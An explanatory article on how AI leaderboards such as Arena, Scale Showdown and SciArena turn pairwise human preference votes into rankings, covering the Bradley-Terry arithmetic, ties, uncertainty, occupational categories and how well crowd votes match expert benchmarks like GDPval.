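# Ranking AI on occupational tasks by human preference votes

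## How votes between two answers become a ranking

Preference voting is a way to measure how well AI does a piece of work. A person looks at two outputs for the same task, without knowing who or what made them, and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a ranking. People use the method mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because much of what users ask of them has no correct answer to check against.

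The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a public website where anyone can vote. The research organisation LMSYS launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. By February 2026 it had counted more than five million votes. Other rankings collect votes from people whose profession the organisers know, or pay professionals to judge work from their own occupation. Several of these rankings reuse Arena's procedure or its arithmetic.

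### Comparing answers or marking them against a checklist

When the site opened, Arena's founders explained that chatbot questions are often open-ended and that it is very hard to write a program to grade the replies. So a human has to judge, either by marking each reply against a list of requirements or by comparing two replies side by side.

The list of requirements is called a rubric. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), investment bankers, consultants, lawyers and primary care doctors wrote 200 tasks based on their own work. For each task, the expert also wrote a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, 29 on average. The score is the percentage passed, so a response that meets 16 of 20 criteria gets 80%. One sample legal task is about who owns the copyright in a dead musician's albums. Its rubric has 22 criteria, including one that limits the memo to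 1,500 words and another that requires the conclusion that the albums are not "works made for hire", a category in US law that would have given the copyright to whoever commissioned them.

A rubric applies the same fixed standard to every response and shows where each one fell short. It also allows someone other than the expert to do the marking. Fennelly and colleagues used a panel of three language models, whose marks matched the human ones 89% of the time. But the total score can understate a serious error. Under the percentage rule, a copyright memo that gets the central conclusion wrong and everything else right would score 21 out of 22, or 95%. A rubric also gives no credit for a good point that its writer did not foresee.

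A voter who compares two memos can weigh all of this at once, including things nobody wrote down. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who set out the site's method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), chose comparison for a more practical reason, which was that they could not expect a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading scale consistently. But a vote doesn't record why the voter preferred one answer or how good either answer was. In the APEX results, OpenAI's GPT-5 met 64.2% of the criteria on a typical task. When Fennelly and colleagues turned the same marks into head-to-head wins and losses, GPT-5 won 77.5% of its contests. Unlike the first figure, the win rate depends as much on which other models took the test as on GPT-5's own work.

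### One battle

Arena calls each contest a battle. A visitor types a prompt, the site draws two AI models, and their answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, there are four buttons. Two of them name a winner, the third records a tie, and the fourth, "both are bad", rejects both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

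Arena protects the blinding in several ways. According to its *FAQ*, votes don't count towards the ranking if people cast them after the models' names appear or in a separate mode where visitors choose the two models themselves. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained a name such as GPT, Claude or OpenAI, because such names can reveal which model is answering.

In the votes that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, the average prompt was 95 tokens (words or parts of words), or perhaps 70 words, and the average answer was 269 tokens. Most conversations ended after one exchange. These short texts are very different from deliverables, the finished work products that occupational tasks require, such as spreadsheets or slide decks.

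### From votes to scores

Each button press is a pairwise vote, one person's choice between two outputs. To get from a heap of these to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two scores. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is 0.56, and the probability is 1/1.56, or 0.64. So a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decisive votes, a lead of 200 means about 76%, and a lead of 400 means about 91%.

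The 400 comes from chess, where the Elo rating system uses the same curve. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with the number e in place of 10, and their scores mostly lie within a few units of each other. Multiplying the scores by about 174 and adding 1000 gives figures that look like chess ratings. Arena calls this rescaling purely cosmetic, and it does not change any prediction.

Suppose models A and B meet 100 times and A wins 64. B and C also meet 100 times, and B wins 64. A and C never meet. Odds of 64 to 36 correspond to a gap of 100 points, so if B's score is 1000, A gets 1100 and C gets 900. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. The method can therefore rank many models even if most pairs rarely or never meet, as long as chains of shared opponents connect them.

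Now suppose that A and C do meet 100 times, and A wins only 70. No three scores can reproduce 64, 64 and 70 exactly. The standard procedure, maximum likelihood, picks the scores under which the votes that people really cast would have been most probable. For the Bradley-Terry model this amounts to a simple condition: each competitor's expected number of wins must equal the number it actually won. A has won 64 + 70 = 134 times. Scores of 1083, 1000 and 917 satisfy the condition for all three:

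| Match | Actual votes | Gap in fitted scores | Predicted wins per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64–36 | 83 | 61.7 |
| B against C | 64–36 | 83 | 61.7 |
| A against C | 70–30 | 166 | 72.3 |

A's lead over B has shrunk from 100 points to 83, although nobody cast a new vote between A and B.

### Why Arena fits all the votes at once

Chess federations instead update each player's rating after every game, using the formula new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K sets the size of the step. If K is 32, a player who is 100 points behind has an expected result of 0.36, so a win raises their rating by 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, and the loser's rating drops by the same amount. Recent games count more than old ones, which makes sense for people because they improve and decline.

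Arena began with this rule too. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the ratings were unstable because the same votes in a different order gave different ratings. For a while the team worked around this by shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders. In December 2023 it switched to fitting all votes together, which it could do because one organisation holds the whole vote history. An AI model with fixed weights does not get better with practice, so there is no reason to favour recent votes. The assumption that weights stay fixed is weaker for models that a company runs on its own servers and can alter without notice.

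The switch also produced an odd result for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one from March 2023 and one from June, whose votes LMSYS had been pooling. Once LMSYS separated them, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152, a gap that implies the older would win about 57% of the time. Voters may have preferred the March version, but the gap could also reflect when its votes were collected. It had left the site in late June, so its votes came from an earlier crowd with possibly different prompts, and it had never been compared with models added later. LMSYS brought it back, and its results held up over the first 1,000 new votes.

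### A score belongs to its pool

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 1100 has no meaning by itself. It is not a pass mark or a percentage of human ability. Ordinary Arena battles don't include human-written answers. A poster in the Hugging Face forum thread *Human level representation?* proposed adding them, or else counting each "both are bad" vote as a human victory over both models.

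The fitted gap between A and B can also depend on which other models are competing. If the Bradley-Terry model described voters perfectly, the gap would stay the same whatever the pool. But a model may do well against one rival's style and badly against another's, and then the gap depends on which matches took place and how often, as it did when C's votes pulled A and B closer together. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that fitted several rating systems to part of the vote data and tested them on the rest. Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system from competitive gaming, gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven.

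On Arena, some pairs of models usually meet more often than others, because the site shows new and leading models more often. To correct for this, Arena gives more weight to votes from pairs it rarely shows. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, this keeps the scores unbiased however the pairs are sampled. But the weighting can't correct for a pair with so few votes that the result is mostly luck.

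### Ties

The formula cannot represent a tie, so LMSYS counted one as half a win and half a loss for each side. The same Hugging Face thread quotes early Arena code that treated "both are bad" votes the same way, so two useless answers had the same effect on the ranking as two excellent ones.

Counting a tie as half a win for each side brings their scores closer together. If the 64–36 match also had 50 ties, A would earn 89 out of 150 possible points from the votes, and its lead over B in the ranking would fall from 100 to 66. When some votes are ties, a 100-point lead therefore means that A earns an average of 0.64 points per vote, and A wins more than 64% of the votes that aren't ties.

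In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of votes in three sets of Arena data were draws. They doubted that a draw shows two models to be equally strong. When they skipped the rating update after each draw, the ratings predicted later battles slightly better, by 1–3% in relative terms, even though those battles still included draws. They then had a language model grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, whereas the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. For example, a strong model and a weak one will tie when asked for the capital of France. This matters for occupational rankings because a field full of easy questions will make models look closer in strength than they are.

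"Both are bad" is the only button on Arena that gives any information about whether an answer was good enough to use, but the ranking discards that information. Chen and colleagues treat the vote as an absolute judgment that neither answer meets the voter's minimum standard. About one in six of the 1.26 million votes they studied, from May 2023 to August 2024, was of this kind.

### How sure the ranking is

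With only 100 votes, a 64–36 result could easily have been 60–40 or 70–30. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. LMSYS at first computed it by the bootstrap, which means drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fitting the scores again. Repeating this many times shows how much each score varies. LMArena's ranking code of December 2025 replaced the repeated fitting with a direct formula. For the 100-vote match, the margin is about 71 points on either side of the estimated gap between the two scores. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so with 10,000 votes it is about 7 points. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, which leaves a margin of roughly 20 points against evenly matched opponents.

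A model's rank is less certain than its score. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each rank, giving the best and worst places a model could hold if the true scores lay anywhere inside their intervals. In the sample output in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, from votes released in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 ranks third with 1093 points and an interval from 1078 to 1108. Among the ten models listed, only the leader's interval is entirely above Grok 4's, and only the bottom two models' intervals are entirely below it, so Grok 4's rank spread within that list runs from 2nd to 8th.

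These intervals account for chance in which votes came in, but not for biases that voters share or for a few votes with outsized influence. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the most influential votes and found that removing 0.003% of all votes could change which model ranked first. This is a worst case, because removing votes at random would not single out those votes, but it is a good reason not to put much weight on which model is first when the top scores are close.

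### How closely the crowd agreed with experts in 2024

This arithmetic is useful only if voters can tell good answers from bad ones. To check this, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's best model, and the weaker Llama-2-13B, and did the same for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave the prompts and unlabelled answers to experts, who looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They then measured inter-rater agreement, which here means the percentage of battles on which two judges reached the same verdict.

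The crowd agreed with the experts in 73–83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79–90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who missed factual errors, and took the figures as evidence that the crowd's votes were reliable.

That reading is a little generous. The match-ups were lopsided, with every judge preferring GPT-4-Turbo at least three times out of four, and two people who both nearly always pick the same side will agree a great deal without looking at the same things. The win rates in the paper allow a rough estimate of this chance agreement, if one treats every verdict as a win or a loss:

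| Judges | Llama-2-13B: observed | by chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo: observed | by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

On single battles, the crowd agreed with the experts only somewhat more often than chance, and in one case no more often than chance. The experts did not always agree with each other much more often than they agreed with the crowd.

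A ranking can still be right despite this, because the votes only have to be right on average. The crowd and the experts did put the same model ahead. Careless votes mostly shrink the gaps between models. The crowd's 81% for GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, and the first expert's 89% to about 370. Errors that all favor the same kind of answer don't average out, and more votes only make the wrong result look more certain. A preference for long, heavily formatted answers would be such an error, and Arena now tries to remove its effect with a statistical adjustment called style control.

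### Three questions to ask of any such ranking

Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. Their "experts" were Berkeley graduate students, who can check facts but are not practising lawyers or nurses. For occupational work, an expert voter is someone with verified training or experience in the occupation whose work is being judged. Everyone else is a lay voter, including specialists whose expertise the organisers have no way of knowing about.

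Voters may see a few paragraphs in a chat window or a complete set of files. They may have written the task, and so know what it was for, or may be reading it for the first time. The meaning of a win also depends on the opponent. Beating another AI model shows which of the two to pick, whereas in GDPval, professionals compare an AI's finished work with a human's in their own occupation. Voters also differ in the time and tools they use. The Berkeley raters had a search engine and several minutes, while a casual visitor may have skimmed.

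Voters are asked which answer is better, but they decide for themselves what "better" means. One person may reward accuracy and another a pleasant tone. The question also produces a winner when both answers are unusable, whereas a manager deciding whether to send a memo to a client needs to know if it is good enough.

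## Arena's occupational leaderboards, built from public votes

In November 2025 Arena, then still called LMArena, began publishing separate rankings for expert questions and for fields of work such as law and medicine. The rankings reuse ordinary battles from the public site, without votes from specially recruited lawyers or doctors, and a language model sorts the battles into rankings based on their prompts. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* presents this as a more scalable alternative to tests that specialists put together by hand, since visitors keep sending new questions about most kinds of professional work.

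### How prompts get their labels

For the Expert ranking, the language model DeepSeek-V3 reads each prompt, without the two answers, and judges whether it shows the reasoning and framing of a specialist. About 5.5% of prompts get the tag. Arena's older "hard" category, for prompts that meet at least six of seven criteria, such as complexity, specificity and domain knowledge, includes roughly a third of all prompts. Only 3.8% of all prompts carry both labels, so about three in ten expert prompts are not "hard". These are mostly advanced questions on non-technical subjects.

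A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the same prompts into 23 fields by their subject or the problem the writer wants to solve. A prompt can belong to several fields or to none. LMArena started from the Standard Occupational Classification of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and adapted it to what visitors ask about. It merged law with government, split computing and mathematics into three fields, and dropped the military field for lack of prompts. It also added a field for writing, literature and language and another for philosophy, religion and theology. Eight fields got their own rankings: law and government, medicine, business and finance, mathematics, the natural and social sciences, software and IT, writing and languages, and entertainment (including sports and media).

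The company expects its tags to be noisier than the judgement of hired experts. It checked the instructions for the expert tag on a sample of Arena data but gave no error rate. The closest measurement is in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which tested the same DeepSeek model on the "hard" label. The test counted a prompt as hard if at least two of four other language models labelled it hard. Of the prompts that DeepSeek labelled hard, 79% met this standard, and DeepSeek found 60% of all the prompts that met it.

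Labeling mistakes matter more when the label is rare. If DeepSeek wrongly gave the expert tag to 2% of ordinary prompts, those prompts would make up about a third of the expert set, because ordinary prompts far outnumber expert ones.

### Who is voting

Both labels apply to the prompt, and Arena never checks the voter's expertise. The prompt is indirect evidence of that expertise, because the person who writes it also votes on the answers. If only a specialist could have written a question, the voter should be a specialist.

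Some of LMArena's published examples show how weak this clue can be. One prompt with the expert tag is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist, a standard topic in advanced economics courses. A lecturer testing the models might type that, but so might a student who has never seen the proof and could not spot a mistake in it, and their votes would count the same. Another expert prompt, which could easily be a coursework question, is about what communication problems and biases might have been involved in a railway incident where a controller misunderstood a track team's message. People often ask about things they don't know, which makes it harder for them to judge the answer.

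The filter can also miss professionals. Scale Labs, which knows its voters' professions, rated 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts about their own field as highly difficult, and 61.2% of medical professionals'. Professionals asked harder questions than other people, but nearly half of the legal professionals' prompts were not rated highly difficult. A filter that looks for expert-sounding prompts may well leave out their routine ones.

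In March 2026, Arena (2026) told users on its help page that the Expert ranking covers prompts "created by expert contributors". This conflicts with the method LMArena described at launch, in which a language model infers expertise from the text alone. It also conflicts with the launch entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), where Arena describes the prompts as coming from "real users".

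Arena does not check the professional credentials of voters in its legal and medical rankings, so they count as lay voters. Someone who read only the help page might expect a site like the one described in Stanford HAI's *MedArena*, where clinicians compare AI answers to their own medical questions. That site admits only clinicians, who sign in through Doximity, a networking service for medical professionals, or give their National Provider Identifier, a registration number for US healthcare providers.

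### What people ask about, and the "generalist" ranking

About 28% of Arena's prompts concerned software when the rankings launched. Writing, literature and language made up 25% and the sciences 17%, with entertainment and business at about the same level. Among expert prompts, software was still first, but mathematics rose to second and the sciences were third. The Expert ranking therefore depends heavily on technical questions, so a model could do well in it without being much good at law or healthcare.

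According to LMArena, Anthropic's Claude models dominated software and mathematics, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled in writing and the sciences. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine.

To find the best "generalist", the company reweighted the votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model so that each field counted equally, with legal votes having the same total weight as software votes. It used only the eight fields with their own rankings. Giving equal weight to a small field such as farming would have let a few votes move the scores a lot.

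Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1445, o3 with 1441 and GPT-5 with 1440. Claude had "thinking" switched on, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers. A model with a ten-point lead over another wins about 51% of the decisive votes between them, and the confidence intervals of all four models overlap, so Gemini's first place does not mean much.

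LMArena describes a generalist as a model that performs consistently across many fields, but its ranking gives the fields equal weight, which produces something close to an average. A model with 1500 points in four fields and 1400 in the other four would rank roughly level with one that had 1450 in all eight. Someone who wants one model for a whole company might prefer the second model, but this ranking would not help them find it. Equal weighting also makes mathematics count as much as medicine, regardless of how many people work in either.

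### Whether a wider spread means better votes

LMArena argues that the expert tag is useful because votes on expert prompts separate the top models more clearly. Having fewer votes could by itself spread out the scores, so the company drew 20 random samples from all votes and from votes on hard prompts, each the same size as the expert set. It then measured the spread of scores among the top 30 models. The last column below converts each spread into a win rate for a model at the top of the range against one at the bottom.

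| Prompts | Spread of the top 30 | Win rate, top against bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 84 points | 62% |
| Hard | 66 points | 59% |
| All | 56 points | 58% |

The matched samples make it unlikely that the small number of expert votes explains the result. But the effect is modest. The top model would win about four more of every 100 decisive votes on expert prompts than on prompts in general.

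LMArena calls the expert prompts a "high-signal subset". The wider spread in scores is consistent with people who write such prompts voting more carefully, since careless votes bring scores closer together, but it could have other causes.

A fall in the number of ties can also widen the gaps between scores. A model that wins 64% of its decisive votes against a rival leads by 59 points if 40% of their battles are ties, but by 79 points if only 20% are. Tang and colleagues found that ties were more common on the easiest prompts, so expert prompts may well produce fewer of them. LMArena matched its samples by number of votes but not by share of ties.

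Shared bias can also widen the spread. If many voters could not follow a technical answer and chose the longer one, their votes would agree closely, and models that write long answers would score much higher than the rest. The ranking would separate the models more clearly but be a worse guide to their quality.

The models may also differ more in ability on hard questions than on easy ones. That would be a good reason to use hard questions, but it wouldn't show that voters judge the answers well. Voters could make more mistakes on hard questions and still produce larger gaps between the models' scores, if the difference in quality grew faster than the mistakes did.

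A better test would be to give specialists, such as lawyers for law and doctors for medicine, a sample of the expert battles without the models' names and see how often they agree with the original voters. Arena's founders ran a similar test in 2024 with Berkeley graduate students and general prompts.

### How closely the Expert ranking matched GDPval

LMArena also compared its results with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark in which professionals compare finished work from their own occupation. It reported "strong alignment" and took this as a sign that sorting many public votes can approximate a carefully built test. If true, this would matter a lot, because public votes are much easier to collect than professional ones.

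The evidence is a comparison of two short lists, GDPval's and Arena's, which have five models in common. GDPval ranked Claude Opus 4.1 first, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4o. LMArena did not know which version of Claude Opus 4.1 GDPval had tested, so the table gives Arena's scores for both versions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | GDPval order | Expert ranking | "Generalist" ranking |
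|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 1 | 1484 ± 17 | 1445 ± 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, without thinking | 1 | 1460 ± 15 | 1436 ± 6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 2 | 1461 ± 17 | 1440 ± 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1465 ± 12 | 1450 ± 5 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 1434 ± 16 | 1414 ± 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | outside the top 30 | 1436 ± 14 |

With the thinking version of Claude, the Expert ranking and GDPval differ on only one of the ten pairs that the five models form. Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead of GPT-5 on Arena but behind it in GDPval. With the other version of Claude, the rankings differ on three pairs because the top three models are in reverse order.

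Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and only 5 of those orders differ from GDPval's by at most one pair, so a match that close would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But 29 of the orders differ by at most three pairs, so a random order would do at least as well as the second comparison about 24% of the time. Whether the alignment looks strong therefore depends on a setting that LMArena did not know.

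The intervals make the comparison even less certain. On Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 by four points, a gap so small that voters would prefer each about half the time, and the version of Claude without thinking is one point further back. The disagreements about these three could easily be due to chance, and so could some of the agreements. The clearest agreement is that Grok 4 and GPT-4o came last, but GPT-4o was the oldest of the five and would probably rank near the bottom on most tests.

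OpenAI's o3 is a partial sixth case. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro in GDPval but was 21 points behind it in Arena's Expert ranking. GDPval ran o3 with high reasoning, while Arena used the model's normal setting, and the company attributed the lower rank to this difference.

LMArena compared GDPval with its Expert ranking. But GDPval balances its occupations, so the "generalist" ranking, which gives eight fields equal weight, is arguably the closer counterpart. It agrees with GDPval less well than the Expert ranking does, and even with the thinking version of Claude, it orders three of the ten pairs differently. One of these differences is too large to attribute to chance in the votes, since GPT-4o, in its ChatGPT version of March 2025, is 22 points ahead of Grok 4 and their intervals do not overlap. GDPval may have used another version of GPT-4o, which could explain some of this. But GPT-4o's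 score also fell more than any other model's between Arena's hard prompts and its expert prompts, so it seems to have appealed to voters mainly on less specialised questions.

The lists show that public votes on expert prompts could identify two models that were also clearly behind in GDPval, but they don't show that such votes can rank the leading models as professionals would.

### The rankings in November 2026

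Software is still the largest occupational leaderboard. In its ranking of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1549 points. Gemini 4 Argon had 1548 and Meta's Muse Wonder 1545. Claude models, which dominated the field at launch, held fifth through tenth place.

A lead of one point means winning 50.1% of decisive votes. Arena would need roughly half a million votes between two models to measure a gap that small. The software ranking has 3.09 million votes for 427 models, so the average model has taken part in about 14,500 battles. Against evenly matched opponents, that gives a margin of error of about six points either way. If the top models had margins of that size, the leader's interval would overlap with those of the next five. The top 15 models lie within 22 points, so the first would beat the fifteenth in about 53% of decisive votes. For help with programming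 questions, price is probably a better basis than rank for choosing among them.

Arena's (2026) overall text ranking had the same two Gemini models in first and second place that day, seven points apart. That ranking is based on 9.24 million votes, so software accounts for a third of all votes, up from about 28% of prompts at launch.

A change in how Arena collects votes may have contributed to this. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two models, and it has counted these votes since May. According to Arena, the prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder and more often involve coding. The visitors also favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry model to remove both effects. It leaves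 out battles that visitors skip, so every vote it counts from these chats picks a winner. Fewer ties tend to mean wider gaps between scores. Scores from 2025 and 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable.

The software ranking can't show which models lead in law, medicine or business, because the leaders differed between fields from the start. At launch, LMArena named GPT-4o and o3 as the high scorers in medicine. By November 2026 they were 101st and 119th in the overall ranking, so it is very unlikely that either still leads in medicine. The launch post named no leader for law or business. Arena updates a ranking for each of these fields, available through the category filter on the text leaderboard. In April 2026 it also released its ranking history as a public dataset with a category column, so anyone can trace how the leaders in a field have changed.

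Models that lead on tests of longer work tasks can rank lower on Arena. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on tasks based on GDPval, Claude Opus 5.5 is first and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third. They are ninth and fourteenth in Arena's software ranking. The two lists need not agree, since GDPval covers many occupations besides software, and Opus 5.5 ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval-AA than on Arena. But a company that wants a model to produce finished work could reasonably choose a different one depending on which list it used.

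### Questions in a chat window

Arena introduces its software ranking and its overall ranking with the same question, "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" This describes many of the prompts fairly well. Among the examples LMArena published, one person wants help with a few lines of Python that calculate the start and end dates of a three-month period, and another wants to get rid of algae in an aquarium. Both prompts count as "hard", but neither has the expert tag. In data from mid-2025, LMArena classed 13% of prompts as long and 18% as part of a conversation with several turns.

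Some of the 23 fields, such as construction and food preparation, are mainly physical work, where a text answer can only give advice. Office work is closer to what a chatbot can do, but the difference is still large. One of the published prompts asks how to enforce an adjudication order in India, in depth and with sources. A good answer might take a page, but a lawyer handling the case would have to read the client's papers, check the order and draft an application that a court will accept. Since March 2026, Arena has had a separate ranking for questions about PDF files that users upload, which covers some of the reading. The legal ranking is based on text conversations, so a model can do well in it without drafting the application.

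## Scale Showdown and SciArena, where the voters' professions are known

Scale Showdown and SciArena use information about the voters themselves, whereas Arena guesses a voter's expertise from the prompt. Scale AI, which sells labelled data and human feedback to AI developers, takes its voters' professions from their résumés. SciArena, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and academic partners ran until July 2026, recruited published researchers and trained them before they voted.

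### How Showdown collects votes

Scale launched Showdown in September 2025, using votes that went back to May 2024. The voters are contributors on Outlier, Scale's annotation platform. According to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), they get free access to leading models through a chat application, which they use for their own everyday questions. The application occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can decline. A Scale product manager said in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) that participation is unpaid and that contributors regard the free access as a perk.

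Showdown users chat with a model they chose, and the application sends their latest prompt to that model and one opponent, whereas Arena usually picks both models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains that users can skip a comparison only before they see the answers, so they can't skip it because of the answers. They can vote for left, right, both good or both bad. After the vote, the application reveals the models' names, continues the conversation from the winning answer and suggests switching to the winning model.

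Voters therefore have some reason to choose carefully, because they go on working with the answer they pick. But one of the two models is always the one they had already chosen, and they may recognise its style. Scale adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for the advantage of being the current model and for length, formatting and loading time. Slower answers won more often, perhaps because people took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Scale fixes Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1000 points, so every other score is relative to that model's.

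### What professionals ask about

In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (January 2026), Gu, Jeong and colleagues analysed 583,043 ordinary prompts and 108,176 prompts from battles. They took each user's most recent job title from their résumé and used a language model to sort the titles into 12 profession groups. This is a weaker check than MedArena's, which admits only clinicians, because a job title doesn't prove that someone has a licence or still practises. A Showdown voter's profession also doesn't make them an expert on every prompt they write, such as when a lawyer asks for help with Python.

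A language model graded the prompts for difficulty, with "high" meaning that answering takes an advanced degree. It rated 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about their own field as high, and 50.7% of legal professionals'. The gap between professionals and other people was smaller in software. Scale's grading instructions put "professional requirements commonly seen in work" under "medium", one level below high, so the percentages reflect how much specialist knowledge the prompts need and can miss ordinary professional work.

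The figures on who asks about each topic are more useful for judging a ranking such as Arena's, which sorts votes by the topic of the prompt. On Scale's application, healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the prompts about health, and legal professionals wrote 3.7% of the prompts about law and policy. The professionals' share was higher for some topics, such as surgery (24%) and drafting pleadings, motions and briefs (17%). Some of the other people who wrote legal prompts may be law students or former lawyers. But if Arena's visitors are at all like Scale's users, most of the votes in its legal ranking come from people outside the legal profession.

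### Testing whether profession changes the vote

To find out whether professions prefer different models, Gu and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test. They fitted one statistical model that took the style of the answers into account but not who was voting, and a second that also included the voter's profession. The second always fits at least as well, because it can give profession no weight. The test asks whether it fits better than it would if the extra parameters were useless:

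LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with profession − log-likelihood without it)

The log-likelihood measures how probable the fitted model makes the votes that people actually cast. If profession had no effect, LR would on average equal the number of extra parameters (the degrees of freedom), which was 209 in this test. That is 11 × 19, the number you would get by giving 12 profession groups their own scores for 20 models. Chance would typically move LR about 20 above or below 209, but the actual value was 392.62, nine times that far above. When Gu and colleagues also controlled for the topic of the prompt, LR was 304.65. Under the test's assumptions, a value that high would come up about twice in 100,000 tries if profession made no difference.

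This is strong evidence that some difference exists, but not that the difference is large, because LR grows with the number of votes. If knowing the voter's profession typically moved a win rate by two percentage points, say from 50% to 52%, it would add less than 2 to the expected 209 with 1,000 votes, too little to notice, but about 160 with 100,000 votes.

Running this calculation backwards gives a rough size for the effect. LR was 184 above the value expected by chance, which over 108,176 battles corresponds to a typical shift of about two percentage points in a win rate, or about 14 points on the Arena scale. With topic controlled, the shift is about one and a half percentage points. These estimates assume that every battle prompt supplied one usable vote. They are also averages weighted toward the largest professions, so a small profession could differ a lot from the rest without raising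 them much.

Controlling for topic removed about half of the excess over 209, so about half of the apparent effect of profession could be due to what people in each profession ask about. The topics were broad, and controlling for narrower ones might remove more. Among prompts about technology, for instance, professionals asked more about running large server systems, while other people asked more about spreadsheets.

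Profession may also be a proxy for location, language or age. Gu reported at launch that Gemini did better with users who did not write in English, and that preferences varied by continent and age. If Scale's engineers and lawyers tend to live in different places, some of the difference between them could come from country or language, because the published test adjusts only for style and topic. The test also treats every vote as independent, although one person can vote many times. If repeated votes inflated the second result by just a quarter, correcting for them would bring it down to 244, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Most Showdown users vote only a few times, so I don't expect the whole effect to disappear, but the odds are probably higher than two in 100,000.

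### Software engineers and everyone else

Gu and colleagues also compared software engineers' votes with everyone else's on 32,535 battles about coding, computing a separate ranking for each group. All four Claude 4.5 entries (Sonnet and Haiku, each with and without thinking) scored higher among the engineers, a difference Gu and colleagues call "a huge bump".

They do not report how many of the votes came from engineers. The Claude 4.5 models also had only about two months to collect votes, since the dates in their names are 29 September and 1 October 2025 and the data stopped at the end of November. A model with 500 votes from engineers would have a margin of error of around 30 points on its score. Since both rankings fix Llama 4 Maverick at 1000, a low opinion of Maverick among engineers would raise every other model's score in their ranking. Claude's rise is therefore informative only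 to the extent that it exceeds the rise for other models.

If the preference is real, engineers may be noticing bugs that other people miss, asking for different kinds of code, or favoring Claude because they are used to it from work. In all these cases, a company choosing a coding assistant for its engineers should probably prefer the engineers' ranking, but that ranking would be a better guide to code quality only if the engineers are noticing bugs that others miss.

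### Who votes, and what Scale sells

Showdown allows each verified person one account, and 95.3% of battles come from people with fewer than 20 each, so a few heavy users can't decide the result. The median user is 31, and 88.6% have been to college. Scale AI also reports that more than half hold an advanced or professional degree, but its "professional" category includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job.

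The doctors and lawyers in this pool first chose to do annotation work for an AI company and then chose to vote. They may be younger than their colleagues, have more spare time or know more about AI. But the pool is large. By March 2026, more than 500,000 annotators had access to the chat application and about 300,000 had tried it, according to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI*. Scale opened a public waiting list at the same time, which could bring in people who do no annotation.

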